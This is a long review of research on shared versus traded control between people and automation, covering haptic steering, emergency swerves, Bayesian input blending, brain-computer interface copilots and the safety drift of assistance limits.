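Most steering experiments fix the car's speed, so they cannot show whether drivers use the help to go faster. When Melman and colleagues let drivers choose their speed, they averaged 113.3 km/h with continuous guidance and 105.7 km/h without it. They also spent 24 per cent of the time above 125 km/h with guidance, compared with 10 per cent without it. Researchers call such changes behavioural adaptation. Sagberg and colleagues found a similar pattern with anti-lock brakes, as taxis with them followed other vehicles more closely than taxis without them.

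Melman and colleagues suggest that drivers speed up when the task feels less risky. The drivers kept some of the safety benefit, since even at the higher speed they would have taken longer to cross a lane line than when steering by hand. But safety depends on more than lane position. At 113.3 km/h a car has about 15 per cent more kinetic energy than at 105.7 km/h, and its driver has less time to respond to something the guidance cannot detect.

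The course ended with a sharp bend that the car could not take at more than about 125 km/h. Lane keeping there did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the two largest errors came from people with continuous guidance. One of these drivers entered the bend at 135 km/h and went as far as 1.4 metres off centre.

The fade-out design prevented the increase in speed. It worked like continuous guidance up to 125 km/h, then weakened steadily and disappeared at 130. Drivers averaged 106.4 km/h with it, almost the same as by hand, and kept the improvement in lane keeping. Fourteen of the 24 never went above 125 km/h during the test, so they had felt the guidance fade only in training. Apparently the prospect of losing the help was enough to hold their speed down. With bandwidth guidance, drivers' speed was also not significantly higher than by hand.

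The drawback of fading is that a driver who speeds anyway loses the help when a steering error would do the most damage. The experiment had no traffic and lasted only about seven minutes per condition. An earlier study by Mars and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between a guided group and an unguided one, but Melman and colleagues point out that comparing different people makes a difference harder to detect.

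Whether haptic help leads to faster driving depends on what the help makes easier. Petermeijer and colleagues describe two studies of gas pedals that pushed back when drivers exceeded the speed limit. Drivers went more slowly with the pedal active, and the effect lasted through tests of five to eleven months.

### Correcting the car without switching it off

In many cars with automatic steering, a firm turn of the wheel switches the automation off. A driver who wants to move half a metre away from a lorry therefore has to take over the whole task and later switch the system back on. The steering manufacturer JTEKT has developed Pairdriver, which lets the driver correct the car's course while the automation keeps running.

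*Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, the company's account of the research, describes three functions. The first lets the driver and the automation act on the wheel together. The second adjusts how the motor responds, depending on whether the two are meant to cooperate or compete. The third feeds the driver's intention into the path planner, so the target can move and the driver doesn't have to keep pushing against the old one. In the spring model, this changes the target angle as well as the stiffness.

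Several drivers tried the system in a real vehicle, and JTEKT reports smooth steering with less effort, but it gives no measurements of how large the improvement was or how well drivers caught the system's errors. The research also assumes that something else has already determined, from the traffic and the driver's state, whether the motor should cooperate with the driver or oppose them. That choice determines how much authority the driver has when the two conflict.

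## When shared control fails, conflicts or is switched off

Most tests of a shared steering wheel are done while the guidance is working. But drivers need control most when the guidance stops, steers the wrong way or is removed after they have got used to it. Researchers have tested all three situations, mostly in simulators and with few drivers.

### Automation that gives up in a bend

A frequently cited result in favour of shared control comes from a simulator study with ten people at the German Aerospace Center. Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, had them steer a car with a sidestick along a winding two-way road at up to 50 km/h. In one mode, strong forces on the stick kept the car in its lane, but the driver still had to push a little in curves and to accelerate. In another, the car drove itself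 and people could take their hands off the stick.

At the end of each driver's last run, the automation failed in a curve. The five drivers who were sharing control all stayed on the road, although some strayed briefly into the opposite lane, while the five who were supervising all ran off the road. If five of the ten would have left the road in either mode, all five would have ended up in the same group by chance only about once in 126 times, so the small sample is not the main weakness.

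The experiment's main weakness is how contrived the failure was. The automation stopped steering completely in a curve, where an unsteered car soon leaves the road. The drivers sharing control already had a hand on the stick and were used to pushing it in curves, while the others were allowed to let go. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of sharing forces from the benefit of holding the stick, and supervising drivers might have done better if they had kept a hand on it.

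Abbink has since described this as a silent failure, but a warning sound accompanied it. The test therefore shows how well people can act once they know something is wrong, and provides little evidence about whether they would notice without a warning. Flemisch and colleagues called the data preliminary and advised caution. Full automation also had a benefit to weigh against the crashes. People completed an average of 35 search tasks on a side screen while the car drove itself, compared with about 7 when they steered by hand.

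### Guidance that steers into traffic

When an automatic system swerves around a pedestrian, the startled driver may fight the wheel. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, compared three ways of handling this with 48 people in a simulator. The car travelled at 60 km/h, and pedestrians, deer or other vehicles entered the lane about one second ahead of it. The automation turned on only then, to steer left around the obstacle.

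For one group of 16 drivers, the software disconnected the steering wheel during the swerve. These drivers felt the motor's movements, but their own steering had no effect on the car. A second group could steer against strong guidance, with a stiffness of about 0.32 newton metres per degree, and a third against weak guidance of about 0.10. Even the weak setting was roughly five times as stiff as the lane-keeping guidance Griffiths and Gillespie used.

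The experimenters told everyone that the automation would always help, and for the first eight obstacles it did. On the last drive, half of each group met an obstacle and got no help, while for the other half the automation swerved into oncoming traffic when there was nothing to avoid.

| Collisions | Wheel disconnected | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation steered correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
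| Automation did nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Automation swerved into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

In one experiment, when the automation was right, drivers who could interfere with it caused collisions that it would have avoided alone. The experiment had no group that steered without help, so it doesn't show whether weak guidance was better than none.

When the automation was wrong, strong guidance was hardly better than a disconnected wheel. Drivers reported that they had recognised the false swerve but could not overpower the motor in time. The wheel still steered the car, but they could not use it effectively within a second.

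In the cases where the automation never turned on, all three groups had full manual control of the car, so any difference between them must have come from what drivers had learned to expect from eight successful rescues. Drivers in the disconnected group said they had relied on the automation, and they reacted late or not at all. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction expected from research on complacency.

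### How reliable the automation has to be

Joost de Winter, a human factors researcher at Delft University of Technology, used these results in 2022 to argue for taking the driver out of emergency steering. He supposed that the automation steers correctly in 99 per cent of cases and swerves into traffic in the other 1 per cent. For strong guidance, the expected number of collisions in 1,000 cases is then:

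990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8 ≈ 55

The same calculation gives 10 collisions with the wheel disconnected and 228 with weak guidance. De Winter added that full automation would still cause the fewest collisions if it were only 75 per cent reliable. The original rates make it possible to check this:

| Cases steered correctly | Wheel disconnected | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
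| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |

The claim is true at 75 per cent, but only just. Each failure rate comes from eight drivers. If one fewer driver with weak guidance had crashed, that group's total would fall from 264 to 232, the lowest of the three. The ranking also depends on how the automation fails. If it did nothing in the other 25 per cent of cases, the totals would be 188 with the wheel disconnected, 160 with strong guidance and 232 with weak guidance.

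A larger problem is that de Winter's calculation treats false swerves as a share of emergencies, although those in the experiment happened when there was no emergency. A car may drive for years between real emergencies, and the software could swerve falsely at any time. As with alarms for rare dangers, a system that handles 99 per cent of real emergencies could still produce as many false swerves as correct ones. With one false swerve for every real emergency, there would be 1,000 collisions per 1,000 emergencies if the wheel were disconnected, 922 with strong guidance and 602 with weak guidance. Weak guidance leads to the fewest collisions once there are more than about 36 false swerves per 100 emergencies.

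De Winter's conclusion therefore holds for a system that rarely swerves without cause. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, making the motor stiff when the software's confidence is high and soft when it is low. This would help in doubtful cases, but the software can also be wrong when its confidence is high, and the wheel would then be stiffest just when the driver needs to override the software.

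### More time, and errors on both sides

Shared control did better in an experiment that gave drivers about four seconds to respond. In *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020), 11 people drove a simulated military vehicle past ten obstacles in each run. The researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and two others from the automation. In one arrangement, the driver pressed a button to take or return control. In another, the automation took over when it predicted a collision. In the third, the driver and the automation shared the wheel.

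Shared control gave the best overall performance. The button arrangement performed worst when the automation missed an obstacle, and automatic intervention performed worst when the driver could not see one. Combining driver and automation also caused occasional collisions with obstacles that both could detect. The conditions suited shared control unusually well, because the driver and the automation each missed a fifth of the obstacles and the drivers knew this. The planner also took the driver's current steering into account, which reduced conflicts.

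Guidance can hinder a driver even when it is correct. For a Delft master's thesis, *Highly Automated Driving*, van Dintel (2019) had 30 people play a game on a side screen while a simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. Five or seven seconds before the car would have reached a stationary vehicle, an alert signalled them to take over. Once they responded, they either had full manual control immediately or kept some guidance through the lane change.

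With guidance, drivers steered more consistently and with gentler sideways acceleration, but they passed closer to the stationary vehicle. The software always planned a four-second lane change. With a five-second alert, drivers took about two seconds to respond, which left only three, so the guidance was still partway through the manoeuvre when they reached the vehicle. The driver and the motor also pushed against each other more after the shorter alert. Drivers hit the vehicle once in 300 takeovers with guidance and four times in 300 without it. That difference is too small to mean much, especially as a logging error shortened the warning in 45 of the takeovers without guidance.

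### When the help disappears

Guidance sometimes ends, perhaps because a sensor fails or the driver borrows an older car. De Winter and Dodou argued in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* (2011) that drivers may then be worse off than if they had never had it.

Part of their argument comes from research on how people adapt to forces. In an experiment by Shadmehr and Brashers-Krug, people reached for targets while a robotic device pushed their hand sideways. The push bent their path at first, but with practice they learned to cancel it and reach in a straight line. When the researchers unexpectedly switched the force off, the hand curved the opposite way because people were still correcting for the push, an error called a motor after-effect. A driver who has adapted to a motor on the wheel could make a similar steering error when the motor cuts out.

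Drivers have so far shown only brief after-effects when guidance shuts down. In the simulator experiment that compared continuous and bandwidth guidance in 32 people, the guidance also shut down without notice just before a bend. Drivers showed short after-effects with continuous guidance but none with bandwidth guidance, which acts only on large predicted errors. However, they had used each system for only about six and a half minutes and knew that it might shut down.

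The other part of the argument is that extra feedback can interfere with learning. According to the guidance hypothesis, people perform better while they have the feedback but worse once it is gone, and stronger guidance leads to a greater loss. They come to depend on the feedback and don't learn to use the information in the task itself. A learner who feels every correction through the wheel may pay less attention to how the road looks when the car begins to drift.

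Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) tested this with a lever that people had to move to a target angle without seeing it. For one group, a physical block stopped the lever at the target on 83 per cent of practice trials. For the other, the block appeared on 50 per cent of trials in the first two practice sessions, 33 per cent in the next two and 16 per cent in the last two. Everyone was accurate with the block, but both groups got worse without it, especially the heavily guided group. The gap between the groups was particularly large after a night's sleep and when people had to move to a new target.

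Driving differs from this experiment because a driver can see the road and can overpower a motor, but not a solid block. The people in the experiment were also learning a new movement, whereas most drivers already know how to steer. The result therefore applies best to learners, and to a generation of drivers who might never steer without help.

Feedback given only for large errors avoids much of this problem. De Groot and colleagues (2011) taught lane keeping in a simulator to people without a driving licence. Some felt the seat vibrate when they were more than half a metre from the lane centre, while others felt it vibrate when they were closer. Both signals contain the same information, but those who felt the vibration only when they were far from the centre kept to the lane better, both during practice and after the researchers removed the signal. When tested again later, they also did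 better than people who had practised without feedback.

De Winter and Dodou argue that feedback only on large errors draws attention to the moments that matter without prompting people to correct trivial ones. They add that it leaves learners to judge the road for themselves the rest of the time, and that it fades without planning because learners make fewer large errors as they improve. The experiment used a vibrating seat, which applies no force to the wheel, so it supports this timing of feedback but is weaker evidence about steering guidance itself.

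Designers still have a reason to choose continuous guidance, because drivers may prefer it. In the experiment with 32 drivers, people were more satisfied with continuous guidance than with the basic bandwidth version, and it freed more attention, so they responded faster to a second task. But this closer coupling also left after-effects, which the bandwidth version did not. The same tension could arise in teaching. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) proposes using a shared steering wheel to teach racing skills, after earlier work that measured mainly the immediate benefits. If the guidance hypothesis applies there too, such a coach will have to reduce its help as the learner improves.

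### The case for sharing and the case for trading

De Winter made his calculation about emergency steering in a debate with his Delft colleague David Abbink. The two had spent about ten years arguing in front of students about sharing and trading control before they published their arguments in 2022.

Abbink blames the familiar problems of automation on trading control, when the same software could share it instead. He thinks drivers should stay physically involved in steering while they remain responsible for what the car does. Airlines can use traded control because they select and train their pilots, who work in pairs and usually have more time to respond. Most drivers are amateurs and have only a few seconds to respond. Abbink accepts that traded control becomes the better choice once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is on.

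De Winter replies that sharing control keeps human error in the system. It only slightly improves routine driving tasks such as lane keeping, which automation already does better alone, and people may use the help to drive faster. Conflicts are also hard to avoid. If the software plans to overtake and the driver wants to stay behind, the two will push against each other, and an annoyed driver may switch the system off. When they agree, the forces may be too weak to feel, so the driver may not know whether the system is on. De Winter thinks that a failure like the one in Flemisch's curve is rare and that, when one happens, investigators examine it so that engineers can remove the cause.

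The two also disagree about automatic emergency braking. De Winter treats it as proof that taking control from drivers can save lives. Abbink excludes it because it acts only when a person could no longer respond, and nobody relies on it for ordinary driving. Its success shows that a machine can usefully take over from a person, but it is not evidence that people can resume control after supervising a machine for an hour.

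Sebastiaan Petermeijer weighed the two cases and found gaps in both. He points out that imperfect automation annoys drivers under shared control too, although drivers on a test track preferred correcting a car that passed too close to a parked vehicle to taking over completely. There is little evidence that keeping their hands on the wheel keeps drivers attentive. The large share of crashes that people attribute to human error also doesn't show that automation would do better, since the law makes drivers responsible for almost everything a car does.

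Petermeijer's solution depends on how complex the surroundings are and how much time the driver will have. In simple surroundings, the automation can detect early that it is nearing its limits and warn the driver well in advance, so trading control works. Mercedes-Benz, for example, initially restricted its hands-off system to certain motorway sections and speeds up to 60 km/h so that it could give ten seconds' warning. Where the limits are harder to predict, a driver who is already steering can correct an error that leaves no time for a handover. In the most complex surroundings, such as a crowded city centre, even shared control would have to give way to manual driving. Petermeijer presents this as a hypothesis, and he sketched the performance curves for the three arrangements rather than measuring them.

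The results with obstacles mostly fit his proposal, but they suggest an amendment. When people had only a second to avoid a pedestrian and the automation was right, they did best with no influence over the steering. Short notice favours sharing control when the automation is likely to be wrong, and letting it act alone when it is likely to be right.

### What driverless cars have changed

In 2022 Abbink said that driverless cars worked only under specific conditions, such as in the less congested parts of some major cities. Waymo has since extended its driverless taxi service to several large US cities, and according to its own analyses, its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

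Waymo's cars still have limits. The company has issued several software recalls, and it carried passengers on city streets for years before opening freeway rides to the public in late 2025.

This record supports de Winter's expectation that automation would keep taking over more of the driving. It fits Petermeijer's scale less well. He put motorways at the simple end and dense city traffic at the complex end, but Waymo opened its service on city streets first. One possible reason is that there is less time to correct a mistake at freeway speed.

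Waymo's safety figures don't settle whether control should be shared or traded, however. Its passengers neither steer nor stand ready to take over, so the figures support removing the driver where the car can manage alone, but they don't measure how safe it is to have a driver supervise. Most driving automation on sale still requires supervision, as George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, and its drivers remain legally responsible while they do less of the driving.

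### Silent failures and the feeling of control

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep some control over an automated system, and responsibility for it, even when the system acts by itself. Its two conditions are tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people, so a car should not keep pushing towards a motorcyclist whom its driver is trying to avoid. Tracing means that responsibility for what the system does must be traceable to at least one person.

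Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned these conditions into four properties that designers can work with:

- The system has clear limits, moral as well as technical, on where it should operate, and something keeps it within them.
- The person and the system have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
- The person has enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
- Someone who is aware of being responsible stands behind each of the system's actions.

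The third property largely overlaps with noticing an error, judging it and correcting it in time. The fourth adds a requirement that a person could fail to meet even while correcting every error, for example by not realising that the job was theirs.

George and colleagues, including Abbink, tested how far drivers experience this kind of control. Twenty-four people in a virtual-reality simulator overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h. Each made four drives with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. Under traded control, the automation disengaged whenever the driver applied more than a slight force to the wheel, and gradually re-engaged once the driver had stopped doing so for a second. In every drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist, as if its sensors had missed them, and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened. Unlike the failure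 in Flemisch's curve, these failures came without warning, but the experimenters had told drivers that the automation might cause collisions.

Drivers responded sooner with shared control than with traded control, and their peak force was lower. Their shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist was also longer, by about a third of a standard deviation. This safety margin is the most useful result because the researchers measured it the same way for both arrangements. They detected responses differently, counting one when opposing forces began under shared control but when the automation let go under traded control. An arm that merely resisted the moving wheel could therefore have counted as a response under shared control. The difference in safety margin was modest (p = 0.03) and one of eight comparisons, so it needs repeating.

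Drivers also rated shared control higher than traded control for having enough control, understanding the car and working with it, though George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high under both arrangements, and the ratings did not differ significantly. They felt responsible because they knew it was their role, even when the system made that role harder to carry out. Some said they felt less responsible when the shared wheel forced them into a movement, and others when traded control left them with nothing to do.

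The researchers predicted 15 links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings, and the data supported only one. The harder the driver and the motor pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. The car followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver, so a well-tuned motor can make people feel understood by software that has no model of what they want.

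Contrary to the prediction, drivers also felt significantly more in control in drives where they had responded later to the failure. Complacency, in which people who feel in control relax and react late, is a doubtful explanation because shared control produced both higher ratings and faster responses. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late response needs a larger correction, which may make drivers feel more in charge. Whatever the cause, a driver's sense of control is a poor measure of how well that driver can prevent a crash.

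George and colleagues present their results as preliminary support for their method, and say the results may not apply to other drivers or other versions of the two systems. The participants were mostly students and academics, they could not brake, and the traded version gave no audible request to take over. The driver was right to overrule the automation in every staged failure, which favours a wheel that is easy to overrule. But that ease also let drivers with weak guidance steer into 29 of the 128 obstacles that the automation would have avoided.

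## Blending the person's commands with the machine's in software

A driver who shares a steering wheel with a motor can feel when their steering conflicts with the motor's. Input blending removes that feedback because the software sends the robot only the combined command. The person learns of a conflict by seeing the robot go somewhere unexpected.

Designers mostly use blending where the person's commands are hard to give or hard to read. A person may have to control a remote robot arm with six joints using a joystick that moves in only two directions. A prosthetic hand picks up faint muscle signals from the forearm, so its wearer might start a grip and leave fingertip sensors to adjust the pressure. Brain-computer interfaces turn brain activity into commands, and their input is often even noisier. *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* (Vanacker, Millán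 and colleagues, 2007) describes an early system that used electrical activity at the scalp to estimate where people wanted to steer a wheelchair. Assistance software then adjusted the estimate before it reached the motors. The results suggested that this could improve driving significantly, but only two people took part, both healthy and on their first day of training.

### How the software combines two commands

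Suppose a person is steering a robot hand towards a table with a cup 30 degrees to the left and a bottle 30 degrees to the right. The software reads a command of 12 degrees left. Its noise model describes how the readings scatter around the intended direction, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 degrees.

The software then works out what the person probably wants, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | command) ∝ P(command | goal) × P(goal)

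The last term is how likely each goal was before the command. If the cup and the bottle were equally likely, a reading of 12 degrees left is about 2.2 times as probable from someone who wants the cup, so the probability of the cup rises to 69 per cent. The machine's own command is to go straight to the likelier goal, 30 degrees left. Finally, the software combines the two commands:

u = (1 − *a*) × u_human + *a* × u_machine

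The weight *a* is the machine's authority over the movement. In this example, it rises in a straight line from 0 when the two goals are equally likely to 1 when the software is certain of one. When the software is 69 per cent certain, *a* is 0.38, and the hand moves 0.62 × 12 + 0.38 × 30, or about 19 degrees left.

The table shows three commands from each of two people. The first person wants the cup, and the software starts by treating every object as equally likely. The second wants the bottle but usually takes the cup, so the software starts by giving the cup a 95 per cent probability. The hand is assumed to barely move between commands, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

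| Person wants | Command | Probability of the cup | Machine's weight | Hand moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 12° left | 69% | 0.38 | 19° left |
| Cup | 24° left | 92% | 0.83 | 29° left |
| Cup | 9° left | 95% | 0.91 | 28° left |
| Bottle | 12° right | 90% | 0.79 | 21° left |
| Bottle | 30° right | 54% | 0.07 | 26° right |
| Bottle | 30° right | 14% | 0.73 | 30° right |

When the software guesses the goal correctly, it smooths out the noise, and the weak third command hardly matters. If it guesses wrong, the hand first moves left while the person is steering right. The person regains control of the hand with the second command because the software treats every correction as evidence about the goal.

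Corrections help less if the person wants something that isn't among the software's possible targets. Suppose the camera has missed a pen 15 degrees to the left. The software's probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent across the cup and the bottle, so three accurate commands towards the pen raise the cup's probability to 95 per cent, and steering more accurately would increase this error.

### Predicting one goal or helping with several

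Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that existing methods of assistance could all fit this pattern, which they called policy blending. The robot predicts what the user wants, then arbitrates between the user's input and its own prediction. Their later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), tested what users consider good arbitration and concluded that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user. The cup example uses only confidence about the goal. A robot could predict with high confidence that someone wants the cup and still be bad at picking up cups, in which case it should leave more of the movement to the person.

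Averaging can also turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. If a lamp stands straight ahead, the person may steer 30 degrees left to avoid it while the machine steers 30 degrees right. Weighting the two commands equally, at 0.5 each, sends the hand straight into the lamp.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) looked for problems of this kind with a program that searches for many types of difficult scenario. The search filled 69 per cent of its grid of scenario types for policy blending, and many of those scenarios ended in collisions. It filled 47 per cent for an alternative called hindsight optimisation. Because the program deliberately searches for difficult scenarios, these figures are a poor guide to how often either method would fail in ordinary use.

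Hindsight optimisation lets the machine help before one goal is clearly the most likely. For each possible action, it estimates how much work would remain for each goal, averages those estimates weighted by the goals' probabilities, and chooses the action with the lowest average. When the cup and the bottle are equally likely, the blending rule gives the machine a weight of zero, so the person gets no help. But moving a centimetre straight ahead brings the hand almost 0.9 centimetres closer to both objects, and with hindsight optimisation the machine can make that movement without knowing which one the person wants. To keep the calculation manageable, the method assumes that the goal will become clear after the next action, so it never makes a movement just to find out what the person wants.

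In the user study for *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), people finished faster and with less input using the new method than using a system that predicted one goal and then blended its commands with theirs. But their preferences were mixed and leaned towards blending. Some of those who liked the newer method gave it only small inputs and let it do the rest. Those who preferred blending had often steered against the newer method's assistance, and at least one of them was still faster with it. The preferences surprised the researchers because earlier work had suggested that people would give up authority for efficiency.

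### An AI copilot for brain signals

Goal inference matters most when the person can't send a clear command. *EEG-based brain-computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control at individual finger level* explains that electrodes implanted in the brain pick up signals with less noise and finer spatial detail than electrodes on the scalp. But implants require surgery and long-term maintenance. A team led by Jonathan Kao at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to make up for the weaker scalp signal with what it called an AI copilot, and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

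The system reads the scalp signal, known as EEG. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a neural network extracts features from the signal, and a Kalman filter turns them into a movement by combining each new reading with a prediction from earlier ones. The copilot then infers what the person is trying to do. Sangjoon Lee, one of the researchers, says in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* that the copilot also uses a video feed of the robot arm, the way the task normally unfolds and the history of the person's control.

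Four people took part in the study, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). In one task, they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robot arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table.

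With the copilot, the healthy participants hit targets at 2.1 times their unaided rate and the paralysed participant at 3.9 times. He could not complete the arm task alone, but with the copilot he finished it in about six and a half minutes, with a success rate of 93 per cent according to the review.

The paralysed participant's unaided rate was about 26 per cent of his assisted rate, so the other 74 per cent of the assisted rate depended on having the copilot. For the healthy participants, about 52 per cent did. These percentages don't measure the machine's share of the work, because the copilot also depended on the person. With eight equally likely targets and no brain signal, even a copilot that moved perfectly would choose the right one only an eighth of the time.

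Comparing people's performance with and without the copilot can't separate the person's contribution from the copilot's. Researchers would also need to run the copilot on a scrambled brain signal, or one recorded during a different task. If it still did nearly as well, the layout of the task would be guiding it more than the person was. This test matters most for the arm task, where a camera tracks the blocks and there are few sensible things to do with them.

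In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández calls the work a preliminary proof of concept. The study included only one patient, and its tasks were not meant to resemble daily life. He also says the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. Whether that is true depends on what the user is supposed to be controlling.

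### What a weak signal can control

In the last row of the cup example, the machine's weight is 0.91, so a one-degree change in the person's command directly changes the hand's direction by less than a tenth of a degree. The person had little control over the path, but their commands together determined whether the hand went to the cup or the bottle.

Giving up some control over movement can be worthwhile for someone who can't steer accurately. The paralysed participant could not move the blocks when he had full control of the robot arm. The copilot gave him more control over the result by taking over part of each movement. Choosing one of eight targets takes only as much information as answering three yes-or-no questions, far less than steering a cursor to the target.

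The gain is limited to goals that the software recognises. The people with the weakest signals, who need the most help, would also find it hardest to correct the help when it was wrong, and better statistics won't remove this problem. Suppose the person who wanted the bottle had a signal twice as noisy. Each command would be a quarter as informative, so it would take about six full commands to the right, instead of two, to overcome the software's estimate that the cup was the goal, even though the software would be using Bayes' rule correctly.

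One answer is to give the person a separate command that the software does not blend or interpret, such as a stop signal. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant with implanted electrodes who remotely drove a Ford Mustang in Michigan from California. He moved a cursor to set the car's speed and steering, and drove at a closed test site and through an obstacle course. The final version of the interface added a click that brought the car to a full stop. In a simulated town with traffic, he then drove as proficiently as people without paralysis. When the signal from the electrodes is clear enough for a person to steer continuously, there is much less reason to let software guess the destination.

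A designer can also free the person from commanding individual movements. In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) argue that when a remote operator and an AI both send low-level commands to a delivery robot, the operator has to work at the machine's pace, which is tiring on a long route. In their system, the operator types an instruction, draws a path on the video or indicates a speed and direction, and the AI steers. This reduced the frequency of takeovers by more than 44 per cent under similar takeover conditions. The coupling is looser than with a blended joystick, which may leave the operator more attention for the street. However, the figure doesn't measure the quality of oversight, because operators could also have failed to take over when they should have.

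### Feeling in control

The sense of agency is psychologists' term for the feeling of causing an action and its effects. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much control they felt they had, but they may report what they believe about the system instead of what they felt.

A less direct measure, intentional binding, uses people's judgments of when events happened. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) had people press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later, and use a fast-moving clock to report when each happened. After a voluntary press, people judged the press to be later and the tone earlier than they really were, so the two seemed closer together. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart. Researchers disagree about whether binding reflects agency or just the belief that one event caused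 another.

Neither measure shows how much influence a person has. To find that out, someone has to change the person's command and see whether the outcome changes.

People can feel in control of a movement they did not influence. In an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley (1999), two people moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects, but one of them was secretly working for the researchers and on some trials forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. If the other person had heard the object's name just before the stop, they were more likely to say they had intended it. A copilot that correctly guesses what someone is about to do produces the same sequence of a thought followed by a matching movement, so the person could easily believe they made a movement that the software made.

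People can also have influence without feeling it. Those who rest their fingers on the pointer of a Ouija board often push it without knowing, and are convinced that it moves by itself. A person using a blended interface might likewise determine the goal with a few faint commands, then feel like a passenger as the machine moves smoothly to it. Making the assistance less noticeable would tend to make people overestimate their influence, while making it more obvious would tend to make them underestimate it.

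### Sharing and switching a telepresence robot

Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, compared both users' feelings and their results with a simulated telepresence robot, a camera on wheels that lets someone look around a distant place. In an earlier system of theirs, the robot returned to its own path whenever the user stopped steering, and users felt they were fighting it.

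In the new version, the user moved a joystick to choose how far to the side the robot should go, up to 5 metres, and the software made the route planner favour routes on that side. The robot always followed the planner, so the user never steered directly. In the alternative, switched control, the robot drove itself until the user took over with a button and the joystick.

Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and guided the robot through a forest with pools of toxic waste that the robot could not detect. Their commands took effect after a one-second delay. In the first experiment, the danger appeared as a green glow on the ground. In the second, a different group had to listen for a clicking Geiger counter and also report animals they saw. Across the two experiments, the researchers excluded 12 people who could not finish without taking off the headset. This left 20 people in each experiment,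 all of whom had tried both kinds of control.

| | First: shared | First: switched | Second: shared | Second: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100) | 48.5 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Time to finish (seconds) | 283 | 287 | 324 | 335 |
| Exposure to the pools | 55.4 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Feeling of control (rating) | 5.30 | 5.10 | 5.45 | 5.65 |
| People who preferred it | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

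None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers calculated that the data on the feeling of control were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The evidence for no difference was weakest for exposure to the pools in the second experiment, where shared control may have had a small advantage.

People who preferred switching often said it gave them more control, while those who preferred sharing said it took less effort or coped better with the delay. These differences in taste cancelled out in the averages. A questionnaire about how much people believe they control events in their own lives did not predict which method they chose.

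Shared control had done better than traded control when drivers had to avoid a motorcyclist. But the telepresence robot moved at about walking pace, and participants knew from the start what it couldn't detect. With that much time and warning, taking over with a button may work as well as sharing control continuously.

### When assistance shifts its own limits

In the cup example, the software recovered from a wrong guess because it took its evidence from the person's commands. Suppose it used the hand's movement instead. It starts with 95 per cent confidence that the person wants the cup, so when the person steers 12 degrees right, the hand goes 26 degrees left. The software treats this movement, which it caused itself, as evidence that the person wants the cup, and its confidence rises to 99 per cent. When the person then steers 30 degrees right, the hand goes 29 degrees left and the confidence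 rises again.

A machine's assistance can also loosen the rules that limit its authority. Some shared-control systems adjust how much they help according to the operator's workload, trust or conflict with the machine, which they measure while helping. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) describes the danger for a pilot. Bad assistance changes how the aircraft moves, so the pilot's commands change. The software estimates the pilot's workload from those commands and uses the estimate to set its limits, which may then allow still more of the bad assistance.

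Their remedy is to run a second, imaginary flight alongside the real one. A mathematical model of the pilot and the aircraft starts from the same state and follows the same target, but receives no assistance. The software calculates the acceptable range of workload from this unassisted flight, so a fault in the assistance cannot move it. A further rule keeps the real flight close to the imaginary one:

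eᵀWe ≤ η²

Here e is the list of differences between the two flights, such as in pitch angle and speed, W sets how much each difference counts, and η sets how far apart the flights may drift. If there were only one difference, its weighted square would have to stay below a fixed number. At every moment, the software allows the assistance closest to the automation's command that stays within the limits. Under the model's assumptions, switching the assistance off always satisfies the limits, so the software always has a permitted option.

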